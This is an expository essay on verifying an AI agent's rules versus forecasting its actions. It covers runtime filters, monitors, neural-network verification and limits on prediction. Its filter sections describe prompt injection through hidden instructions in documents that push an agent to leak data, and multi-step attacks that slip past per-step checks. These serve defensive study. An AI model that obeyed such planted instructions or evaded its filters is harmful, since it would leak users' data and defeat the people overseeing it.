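# Knowing that an AI agent keeps its rules versus knowing what it will do next

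## Two questions about an agent: what it will never do, and what it will do next

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a task. Examples include a program that trades shares for a pension fund and the software that steers a driverless car. People who have to live with such systems want them to be predictable, but that word covers two kinds of knowledge. The first is assurance that the agent will keep a rule, such as that the trading program will never exceed its budget or that the car will never pass a red light. This is mostly what a regulator wants. The second is a forecast of a particular action, such as that the program will buy at ten o'clock or that the car will turn left at the next junction. A trader betting against the program wants this kind of knowledge.

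Official discussions often treat the two questions as one. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts from the demand that military AI should do what people expect of it, then asks what "predictable" could mean for such a system. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) reports a dialogue on military AI whose panelists treated technical reliability as a measurable property of a system under specified conditions and distinguished it from trust, which also depends on oversight. One panelist defined trust as the perception that a system will "reliably perform as expected", which covers both expecting it to keep a rule and expecting it to make a certain move.

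### Policies, runs and properties

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given what has happened so far. "Sell at noon" is a policy. So is "sell as soon as the price rises above yesterday's close, or at three o'clock if it hasn't by then", where the time of sale depends on the market. A randomised policy leaves part of the choice to chance, as when a trader rolls a die each morning and sells at the hour it shows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) writes a policy as π(d | c), the probability that the agent takes decision d when its inputs are c. If a policy has no randomness, then for any given inputs one decision has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0.

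A run is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as a day's trading or a single car journey; computer scientists call it a trace. A property is a condition that each run either meets or breaks, such as "never spends more than 100 dollars". An agent is sure to keep a property only if every run its policy can produce meets the condition, including the unlikely ones. A good record isn't enough to show this, because even after a thousand days without a violation, the next day may bring a situation that none of them contained.

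Overseers and adversaries both have an interest in foreseeing an agent's conduct. An overseer is a person or body entitled to assurance about that conduct, such as a client, a regulator or a court. An adversary is a party that gains from anticipating the agent's actions, to the agent's disadvantage. One firm can fill both roles. For example, a bank may oversee its own trading agent while trying to predict what a competitor's will do.

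### One block of shares, eight slots

Suppose a client gives an agent a large block of shares with a mandate to sell the whole block in one of the day's eight hourly slots. A sale this large pushes the price down. A rival who knows the slot can sell the same share shortly beforehand, wait for the agent's sale to lower the price further, and buy back at a profit. The client loses money because the rival's selling has already lowered the price the agent gets. For simplicity, assume that a correct guess transfers a fixed sum from the client to the rival and a wrong guess transfers nothing.

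Here the client, as overseer, asks whether the agent will keep the mandate, while the rival, as adversary, asks which slot the agent will use.

In each slot the agent either sells the block or waits, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible runs. Eight of them contain exactly one sale and so keep the mandate. One contains no sale, and in the other 247 the agent sells two or more times, so it sells shares the client does not own. The client needs to know that the day's run will be one of the eight that keep the mandate, but not which one. Even if the rival assumes that the agent will keep the mandate, the rival still has eight possible runs to choose from.

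### Why one answer does not supply the other

Suppose the agent has let slots 1 and 2 pass, and a leaked order shows that it will sell in slot 3. The rival now knows the agent's next move, which is what he wanted. The leak does not help the client if she doesn't know what rules the software follows, because the agent could sell again in any of the five remaining slots. Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible continuations, only waiting in all five slots keeps the mandate. An observer can therefore be certain of the agent's next move without knowing anything about whether it follows the rule.

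A lock between the agent and the exchange produces the opposite case. The lock rejects every order after the first sale, and sells the block in slot 8 if no sale has gone through by then. Each morning, the agent picks one of the eight slots at random, with equal probability, and sells in that slot. A client who has inspected the lock and trusts it to work knows that the mandate will hold whatever the agent's software does. But a rival who has inspected the lock and knows how the agent picks will name the right slot only one day in eight, on average.

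*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a self-driving car is about to set out for the mountains in rain and fog and can choose its own route and driving style. The passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely, but they do not need to know every turn. The paper argues that anticipating every step of a general-purpose system is impractical and may even be undesirable, because people want such systems to produce things they could not have produced themselves. It aims for a good estimate of where a system will succeed or stay safe and expressly does not seek full verification, so the passengers would get a probability of arriving safely rather than the kind of guarantee the client gets from the lock.

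Even when an agent's rule is known, chance can make its next move unpredictable. According to what people call Vinge's principle, so can the agent's skill. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when its final goals are known.

It is also possible to know both answers at once. If the agent keeps the lock but drops the random draw and sells in slot 3 every day, the client and the rival will both have their answers after a week or so. The rival profits every day even though the agent keeps its mandate perfectly, because the mandate governs the number of sales, not the price.

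Bellot and colleagues give an example, with no random draw in it, where an observer can answer neither question. A medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and it has learned exactly how each one works in the patients it has treated. Its owners want to use it on patients who also take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a single value. The paper describes two models of the disease that agree on every observation made so far but disagree about these new patients. In the first model, treatment 1 succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment 0 in one. In the second, treatment 0 succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment 1 in two. The AI will pick whichever treatment its own internal model favours, and its past behaviour is equally compatible with both models. The owners therefore cannot predict which treatment it will choose. They also cannot promise a regulator that it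 will never choose treatment 0, or that it will never choose treatment 1.

The same paper defines two terms for what is missing. An agent is "weakly predictable" in a given situation if an observer can prove that a particular available decision will not be taken, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one. When the ruled-out decision is unsafe, weak predictability amounts to a safety guarantee. Weak predictability of this kind is close to what the client asked about, and strong predictability is close to what the rival asked about.

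The fit is imperfect because the two definitions concern a single decision by an agent that always takes what it believes to be the best option. The mandate covers a whole day, and a seller that draws lots among equally good slots has no single best slot to identify. The medical example also has only two treatments, so ruling one out would reveal the other. With eight slots, an observer can rule some out and still be far from knowing which one comes next. An agent that wants to be both trustworthy and hard to anticipate has to rely on that difference.

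The two questions are also connected. An observer who knew the agent's entire policy could answer the client's question completely and the rival's as far as chance allows. If the block is still unsold at slot 8, anyone who knows the mandate and trusts the agent to keep it also knows the agent's next move.

### Aguirre's question and a reply from computer security

This guessing game has higher stakes in war than in a market, where the loser only loses money. Anthony Aguirre described the wartime conflict in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a November 2020 post written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. He argued that a commander needs to know under what conditions a weapon that selects its own targets will act, against what, and how. Once such weapons fight one another, however,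 that knowledge becomes a liability if the enemy has it too. Aguirre expected designers to be torn between simple rules, which a user can understand, and a high degree of improvisation, which makes a weapon more effective but harder to predict. Militaries would also be competing on speed of reaction. He feared that the weapons would end up responding to each other in ways nobody could predict, and too fast for a human to step in.

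A reader on the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the post appeared, remarked that it did not point to any particular topic for technical research on AI safety. Aguirre suggested studying whether the need for predictability and control can be reconciled with the need for a system that an adversary cannot exploit, or whether the two are "in hopeless tension". He thought the answer would matter beyond weapons, in any world where many AI systems compete hard with one another.

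Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, replied that computer security had already settled the matter. When a system behaves in a way that security engineers do not understand and that contradicts their beliefs about how it works, they treat the behaviour as a bug and probably as a step towards a break-in. He gave the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers regard every crash as a security problem. The system is not supposed to crash, so a crash proves that some belief about it is false, and the belief that it is secure may be false too. Yudkowsky concluded that resistance to exploitation depends on predictability, stability and control, in AI as in computing generally.

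He allowed a few narrow exceptions, where designers randomise within a constrained and well-understood range. Operating systems load the parts of a program at random places in memory, so that an intruder who has found a flaw does not know which address to target. Cryptographers draw private keys at random. Neither practice randomises the code itself. The selling agent behind its lock has the same design, since the lock is fixed like the code and the slot is random like the key.

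In a follow-up post, one reader doubted that the OpenBSD example applies widely. The reader argued that crashes are so alarming there because the system is written in C, where a single corrupted memory address can lead to control of the whole machine, and that in most programming languages a crash rarely points to a security hole. Another reader answered that the principle holds in any language. If a safety-critical system does something its builders thought impossible, they have misunderstood it, and their safety claims depended on that understanding. For overseers, this answer seems right. A client who sees the lock let through a second sale should stop trusting her other beliefs about it, whatever language its programmers used.

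But "exploit" can mean two things, and most of Yudkowsky's argument addresses only one of them. An intruder exploits a system by making it do something its builders never intended. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about secure software, deals with this kind of attacker, an intelligent opponent who searches for odd interactions that the programmers did not think of. Removing every behaviour that nobody understands is sound advice against such an opponent. The rival in the share market can exploit the agent without finding a bug. He profits when the agent does exactly what its builders intended at a time he predicted, and he profits more if the agent's workings become clearer to him as well as to the client. Only the part of the reply that Yudkowsky presented as an exception protects against him.

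The protection this gives depends on the size of the range. A private key comes from a set so large that guessing is hopeless, but a rival who blindly picks one of eight slots will still be right one day in eight. Yudkowsky also set adversaries aside because he did not expect to face any in aligning a very advanced AI, unless the effort had already failed. That may be true in his field, but a trading agent faces adversaries every working day.

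Aguirre's weapons are the harder case. Designers can draw a drone's patrol departure time at random, much as the selling agent draws its slot. But a manoeuvre that the drone improvises under attack is not obviously a number, and the reply does not explain how a designer would confine it to a range that the drone's commander understands.

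## What it means to verify a property of an agent

Computer scientists treat a property as a set of runs. In the share-selling example, the client's mandate is the set of the eight runs that contain exactly one sale. According to *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008), a system satisfies a property P when every run in T, the set of runs the system can produce, is also in P (T ⊆ P). An agent that always sells in slot 3 can produce only one run, while an agent that picks its slot at random can produce eight, and both satisfy the mandate. To verify the mandate, the client has to establish that every run the agent can produce contains exactly one sale.

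### Safety, liveness and probability

"Never sells twice" is a safety property, meaning that it requires that nothing bad happens. According to Clarkson and Schneider, an observer must be able to detect the bad thing in finite time, and no later event can remedy it. Every run that breaks a safety property therefore has a finite opening stretch such that any run with the same opening also breaks the property. For the selling agent, that stretch ends with the second sale.

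A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If the client drops the deadline and lets the agent sell on any future day, "sells the block eventually" is a liveness property. However long the agent has waited, it can still sell tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a breach. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "sells exactly once" combines "never sells twice" with "sells eventually".

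If the client restores the deadline, "sells by slot 8" becomes a safety property, because eight slots without a sale are a visible breach that no later sale can repair. This is a good reason for overseers to insist on deadlines.

Other assurances come with a probability. Suppose the line to the exchange loses one order in ten at random. The agent sends its first order in slot 7 and, if the line loses it, tries again in slot 8. Both attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agent sells by the close with probability 0.99. The promise "sells by the close with probability at least 0.99" is therefore true, even on a day when the line loses both orders and the client is left with her shares. No single day can confirm or refute the promise because it is a hyperproperty, meaning that it concerns the whole set of runs and how likely each one is.

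### What a monitor can enforce

Many security mechanisms watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

His argument starts from what the monitor can observe, which is only the run in progress. The monitor therefore has to judge each run by itself, which excludes a condition like the 0.99 promise. It also has no information about the future, so it cannot let an unacceptable run continue because a later step might repair it. The run might stop before then. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. For any rule that fits these limits, every breach appears at a definite moment and no later step can undo it, which is the definition of a safety property.

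Such a monitor cannot enforce "sells eventually", because halting an agent never makes it sell. Schneider gives the example of an online seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

A monitor that can only watch a program and halt it also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent it, because time keeps passing. Halting can't guarantee "sells by slot 8" for the same reason. The lock described earlier can guarantee it only because the lock sends its own order if no sale has gone through by slot 8. Later theorists proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some properties beyond safety.

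Schneider also points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule automatically enforces every weaker one. In the extreme case, a lock that rejects all orders never allows a second sale. A count of breaches is therefore weak evidence of a monitor's quality without a count of the legitimate work it blocked.

### Proofs about the policy

One way to gain assurance is to prove something about the agent's own policy. Suppose the selling program keeps a flag that is off in the morning. It sends a sell order only while the flag is off, and turns the flag on in the same step. The statement "if the program has sent an order, the flag is on" is true at the start of the day, and no step the program can take makes it false. So the program never sends a second order.

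This short argument covers every run, including runs under market conditions nobody has seen before. Computer scientists call it an invariance argument, and it is the usual way to prove a safety property. To prove liveness, they typically find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of slots the agent may still let pass.

Schneider observes that a program needs no monitor once somebody has proved that it satisfies a rule. But the proof applies to the program as the prover described it. If the exchange executes one order twice, the client ends up with two sales even though the proof is valid.

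### Filters that block actions

A runtime filter checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action is in the permitted set, meaning the property still allows it given what has happened so far, the filter lets it through and updates its record. Otherwise, the filter blocks it. For "never sells twice", the record can be a single bit that shows whether a sale has gone through. The day begins without a breach and no permitted action creates one, so the day ends without a breach.

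This procedure doesn't require predicting the agent's actions. The filter checks each action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect, so the client's lock works whatever software runs behind it. The rival in the share market, by contrast, needs to know the choice in advance. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, make this explicit for FORGE, a filter for agents built on language models. They treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, and do not model why it makes its choices.

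For some rules, the filter does have to look ahead, but it doesn't have to predict the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery drone must never run out of charge in the air. Once the battery is empty, blocking an action won't help, so the filter has to turn the drone back while it can still reach its base. To do this, the filter needs information about the battery and the wind, but not about the route the drone would have chosen.

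Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the filter before it has any outside effect, and if the facts the filter uses correctly describe what has happened. Schneider also requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the filter.

The record also has to go back far enough to cover the earlier steps of an attack, because a filter that judged each step in isolation would miss a breach built from steps that each look harmless. *STAC*, a set of recorded attacks on AI agents, contains breaches of this kind, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 90% for them.

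### Tests and their confidence bounds

An overseer who cannot read the program or put a filter in front of it can still test it. If the probability of a breach in each run is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 runs without a breach, she can therefore state with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one run in a hundred. The 95% describes the method, since an agent with a breach rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

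Ruling out a small probability of a breach takes many clean runs. A thousand clean trading days give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of a breach per day. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in a year of 250 trading days is about 53%, so the record does not rule out an agent that is more likely than not to break its mandate within a year. To lower the bound to one in a million, the overseer would need about three million clean runs, and no number of clean runs can establish that the agent will never break its mandate.

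The calculation also assumes that the tested runs resemble the later ones. An adversary has an incentive to make them differ by finding a rare situation in which the agent fails and bringing it about.

### Proofs about neural networks

It is easy to prove a property of the selling program with its flag because a person wrote the program and can read it. A neural network is a large number of learned weights, and reading them explains very little. The best-known attempt to prove something about a network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes in measurements such as the speeds and directions of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises a horizontal manoeuvre. As *Reluplex* (2017) explains, the system's developers had worked mainly with a large lookup table. A neural-network version raised new certification problems because developers train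 and test a network on a finite number of cases, but it then has to handle all the others.

Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The properties to verify have the form "for every input in this region, the network scores the advisories correctly". Such a region contains, for practical purposes, infinitely many inputs, so no set of tests could cover them all.

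The networks consist of units that compute max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes it possible to prove a property by checking cases. For example, suppose a network takes one input x and outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. Three cases cover every possible x. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so the network outputs 0. If x is greater than 0 and at most 1, only the first unit's output is positive, and the network outputs x. If x is greater than 1, both units' outputs are positive, and the network outputs x − (x − 1) = 1.

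Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 30 units has 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of them. It translates the network into linear equations plus one constraint per unit, adds the negation of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies everything. Such an input would be a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the algorithm lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units that keep needing repair. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that the units' constraints cause most of the difficulty, and that the algorithm can often disregard many of them.

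Reluplex is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. In the worst case, it has to go through all the combinations. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Reluplex handled the ACAS Xu properties on a network of about 13,000 parameters.

By 2025 the field had better tools and an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a set may total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates guaranteed bounds on each layer's values and passes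 them on to the next layer. If the final bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it divides the problem and repeats the calculation. It can handle several network designs that Reluplex was not made for, including the transformer, which today's language models use.

Even so, Kaulen and colleagues call neural-network verification an open problem, and ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks eight years after Reluplex. One competing tool, NNV, includes a method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

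Most of these proofs also cover only one of the many decisions in a run. A proof that the network gives the right advisory does not establish that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how both fly afterwards. Some tools model the network together with the machine it controls, so they can check, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. The competition tests proofs about single decisions.

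### Rules for language-model agents

A language model with 26 billion parameters, modest by current standards, has two million times as many as the 13,000-parameter network in the ACAS Xu work. People who want firm rules for agents built on such models have mostly turned to filters. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software to send an email, run some code or change a booking, so each call is a natural place for a check.

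In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. If told to empty a mug over a laptop, the robot may still fill the mug, but the rule stops it before it pours. The team tested the system on 750 risky coding cases, 250 risky robot tasks and eight traffic situations for a self-driving car. The rules cut the share of dangerous instructions the robot carried out from as much as 79% in some categories to zero in all ten. The car broke no traffic law in the eight situations.

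These are good results, but the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks it then tested. Rules written by a language model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic offences. One of these rules banned all pouring, even onto houseplants, which makes it an example of Schneider's overly strict monitor. The handwritten rules also raised false alarms. They flagged 333 programs in the coding test, and human inspectors judged 58 of these harmless.

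*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model as part of the guard. The system extracts rules from written regulations and company handbooks and turns them into logical formulas. When an agent acts, the guard uses models to judge whether each condition in the relevant formulas holds. It then estimates how likely the situation is to be safe with the action and without it, and compares the two. One step checks the formulas formally, but the verdict depends on models that can misread the situation, so the guard offers the same kind of assurance as testing, which is a measured error rate. The guard had a moderate effect in live use. Among tasks that a web agent completed successfully on the software platform GitLab, the share that complied with the rules rose from 23% to 51%.

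FORGE, the filter built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph of which messages and files may have influenced each action. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing an attacker's hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent then opens a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. Each of these actions can be legitimate. FORGE blocks the email because the recipient is outside the company and the email's history contains both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The team tested this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with such hidden instructions, using 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds.

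*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automatically compiles a written rulebook into a filter. A language model proposes the rules, and a program without a language model then checks whether they can work at all. The check is necessary because the model, given the instruction to authenticate the user before any action, produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no user could ever have been authenticated. A structural defect appeared in 37% of the rules proposed for an airline's customer service.

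| Filter and test | Rule-breaking or successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 79% per category → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% | About 1 ms to evaluate a rule's condition; tasks take 9.8 s |
| ShieldAgent, recorded web sessions (Chen and colleagues) | 90.4–91.7% of sessions judged correctly | 4.0–5.6% false alarms | 31–34 s per session |
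| FORGE, AgentDojo (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | Mean run 5.9 s → 7.7 s |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | Microseconds per decision |
| NOMOS, airline service (Yu and colleagues) | 66.3% → 2.6% of calls that change data | Success rate rose | Microseconds per decision |

The tests differ in their agents, tasks and definitions of a breach, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters, but they do show that checking a fixed rule takes almost no time. Longer delays occur when a guard calls a language model or when a blocked agent has to try something else.

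The amount of legitimate work the rules prevent varies more, and depends largely on how strict they are. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE with a stricter set of rules, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted content. The rate of successful attacks fell slightly further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its ordinary tasks.

Blocking forbidden actions can also help an agent do its job. In customer service, a forbidden change to a booking may alter the records so that the agent can no longer complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that filters can help by stopping such changes before they are made. Its main result, as cited by Yu and colleagues, is that four handwritten checks raised a small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. FORGE raised the average success rate of three larger models on a similar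 test from 74.7% to 81.5%.

A filter with fixed rules should let no breach through, yet some figures in the table are above zero. AgentDojo counts certain attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the forbidden call. Without those attacks, FORGE's rate falls to 0.2%, and the remaining cases concern the agent's written reply to the user, which did not pass through the filter. In the airline test, Yu and colleagues counted breaches against a reference version of the rulebook, and the remaining 2.6% probably come from clauses that the compiled rules missed or stated too weakly. The filter guarantees T ⊆ P only for the P it was given, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule set that always returns the same verdict for the same input may still be incomplete.

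The zero in the banking test, which comes from 288 attacked runs, needs similar caution. Even if the runs were independent, the confidence bound would rule out only success rates above about 1%. Any argument for a lower rate has to rest on the rules themselves, which allow payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before.

*Sapien* (2026) uses a test that better fits a filter's guarantee. It assumes that the agent may propose any tool call and checks whether the rules would let an attack through. The evaluation replays known attacks and has another AI model search for a harmful sequence that the rules permit. This search looks for members of T outside P, whereas an ordinary benchmark run records what one agent happened to try.

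### Rice's theorem

A sceptic may object that verification is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This is because, for any program Q, we can build a selling agent that runs Q first and sells the block twice once Q finishes. If Q runs forever, the agent never sells, so it keeps the rule "never sells twice" exactly when Q runs forever. A procedure that could check every possible agent for double selling could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

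The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove something about a particular program, as the flag argument does in a few lines. Builders can also design programs so that their properties are easier to prove. In a scheme called proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, the supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys a rule, and the customer's computer only has to check the proof. A network of max(0, x) units performs a fixed, finite calculation, so a complete method like Reluplex always reaches an answer eventually, though it may take too long to be practical. Palumbo and colleagues chose to write FORGE's rules in a restricted language in which every check is certain to finish.

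With a filter, the client does not have to analyse the agent. She can put the agent that runs Q behind her lock. She may never find out whether it would try to sell twice, but the lock will reject a second order.

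## What it means to forecast an agent's actions

Because of the lock, the client doesn't need to predict what her agent will do, but the rival does. The rival needs an action forecast, which is a prediction of the action an agent will take at a given moment. A complete forecast gives every available action a probability, such as 1/8 for each of the eight slots.

How accurately an agent's actions can be forecast depends on the observer as well as the agent. Suppose the selling program picks its slot each morning by putting the date and a secret number through a long, fixed calculation that scrambles them thoroughly. The calculation involves no chance, so an observer with the secret number and a computer can predict the slot every day. An observer without the number will see slots that look random and guess correctly about one day in eight. An observer with the number but only pencil and paper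 may not finish the calculation before the market closes.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in a given family can reach with limited computing power, time and data. With unlimited resources, this error falls to zero unless the outcome depends partly on chance, in which case some error always remains. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

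### Best guesses and entropy

The rival can measure his uncertainty in two ways. The best-guess probability is his chance of being right if he names the most likely action. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each action, and is measured in bits. If an agent is equally likely to pick any of eight slots, the best-guess probability is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits.

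The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A sells in slot 1 on half of all days and on the other days picks evenly among the other seven slots, so each has probability 1/14. Agent B picks evenly among the first four slots.

- Agent A has a best-guess probability of 1/2 and an entropy of ½ × log₂2 + ½ × log₂14 ≈ 2.4 bits.
- Agent B has a best-guess probability of 1/4 and an entropy of log₂4 = 2 bits.

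Agent A is harder to predict as measured by entropy, but a rival who gets one guess a day and wins a fixed sum for each correct guess will earn twice as much from agent A as from agent B. Entropy would matter more if the rival had a source inside the client's office who answered yes-or-no questions. The rival would then need two questions to find agent B's slot and about 2.4 on average to find agent A's. In the share-selling game, the client should judge her agent by the best-guess probability.

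### Vinge's principle

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its every move, and *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, and the programmers could not play that well. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who ran into the problem when he tried to write about intelligences greater than his own.

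The argument is valid, but it only shows that the programmers will miss some moves. A club player can often foresee that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its move when only one is legal. Yampolskiy applies the same argument to a system smarter than any person in his claimed proof, but he accepts that better-than-random forecasts are still possible.

As a spectator learns more about Deep Blue's strength, he becomes more confident that it will win but less sure which moves it will make. Yampolskiy mentions a parallel in physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules, and found that some can be predicted on a coarser scale even though there is no shortcut to predicting their details.

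Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. The argument about moves doesn't support this, because the client's lock gives her a guarantee without a forecast of actions. Arbital's more careful conclusion is that someone who approves the design of a more capable agent has to reason about whatever actions it might take, without knowing which ones it will take. A proof that every possible run meets a property is reasoning of this kind.

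### Where the argument stops

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper. The entry allows for this, since it says only that the programmers give up predicting the moves "without machine aid". A person who runs the program can also play as well as Deep Blue, so the second premise is false for her and the conclusion no longer applies. But working on paper would take absurdly long, and a copy on identical hardware finds the move no sooner than Deep Blue does. Running the program therefore gives a forecast only if the observer has a faster machine or a head start.

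The principle also excludes domains simple enough for people to play perfectly. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary person can learn to play it perfectly. Even in this game, all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly, so an observer watching two perfect players can be certain of a draw without knowing where the first will start.

The argument also doesn't apply to an observer at least as skilled as the agent. A stronger chess engine may well predict most of Deep Blue's moves, and a trading agent can't count on its skill to hide its plans from an equally capable rival. But superior skill doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A grandmaster can't tell which blunder a beginner will make. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point, that an AI system less competent than people overall may still surprise them if it searches among options they handle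 badly.

### Surprise from skill and surprise from dice

A strong chess player and a die are both hard to predict, but for different reasons. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second machine picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, he is equally unsure what each machine will play, and both measures of predictability are the same for the two machines. But he expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose to any good opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should suspect that it is better than he realised, whereas an unlikely move by the random machine is probably a mistake.

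The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in whether the spectator can reduce them. With a faster computer or better training in chess, he could forecast more of Deep Blue's moves, but neither would help him predict the roll of a fair die.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Vinge's principle limits what observers less skilled than the agent can predict. Bellot and colleagues study what an observer can predict from a record of an agent's behaviour once conditions change. They derive limits that hold for observers of any skill who have no other evidence.

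Bellot and colleagues make three main assumptions. The first is that the agent behaves as if it had a model of causes and effects in the world, and it chooses the action with the best average outcome under that model. The second is that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the environment where it learned, a condition they call grounding. The third is that the observer can see the agent's circumstances, its decisions, and how well each decision turned out. In support of the first assumption, they cite a result by Richens and Everitt that agents able to adapt to enough different conditions must have learned a causal model.

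In the medical AI's original environment, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug would impose on everyone. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them, or 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen what happens when a drug forces the other 60% to the same blood pressure, so the AI's model may predict success for any share of them, from none to all. The bounds on its predicted success rate are therefore 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and 20% to 80% for treatment 0.

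To rule out treatment 0, the observer has to show that the AI must consider treatment 1 better, even in the least favourable case. That case gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the proof fails. The least favourable case for treatment 0 gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

Now suppose that 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, and that patients who both had it and were treated successfully made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. The AI would have to expect a success rate of 80% to 90% from treatment 1 and 30% to 40% from treatment 0. Because the lowest possible rate for treatment 1 is higher than the highest for treatment 0, the observer could prove that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Old behaviour is more informative when the new conditions were already common in the record.

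The bounds are exact for changes like this, which fix a variable at a known value. Whenever the bounds fail to rule out an action, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the whole record but in which different actions are best. A better analysis of the same record would not narrow the bounds, but records from several environments can. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no record can rule out any action.

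The bounds also loosen gradually when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the AI's beliefs about its original environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the two figures fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that agrees with the intended one in at least 90% of successful cases, they fall instead to −0.64 and −0.82. If the two goals have no known relation, both figures fall to −1, and the observer learns nothing from the record.

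### Forecasts of success and safety

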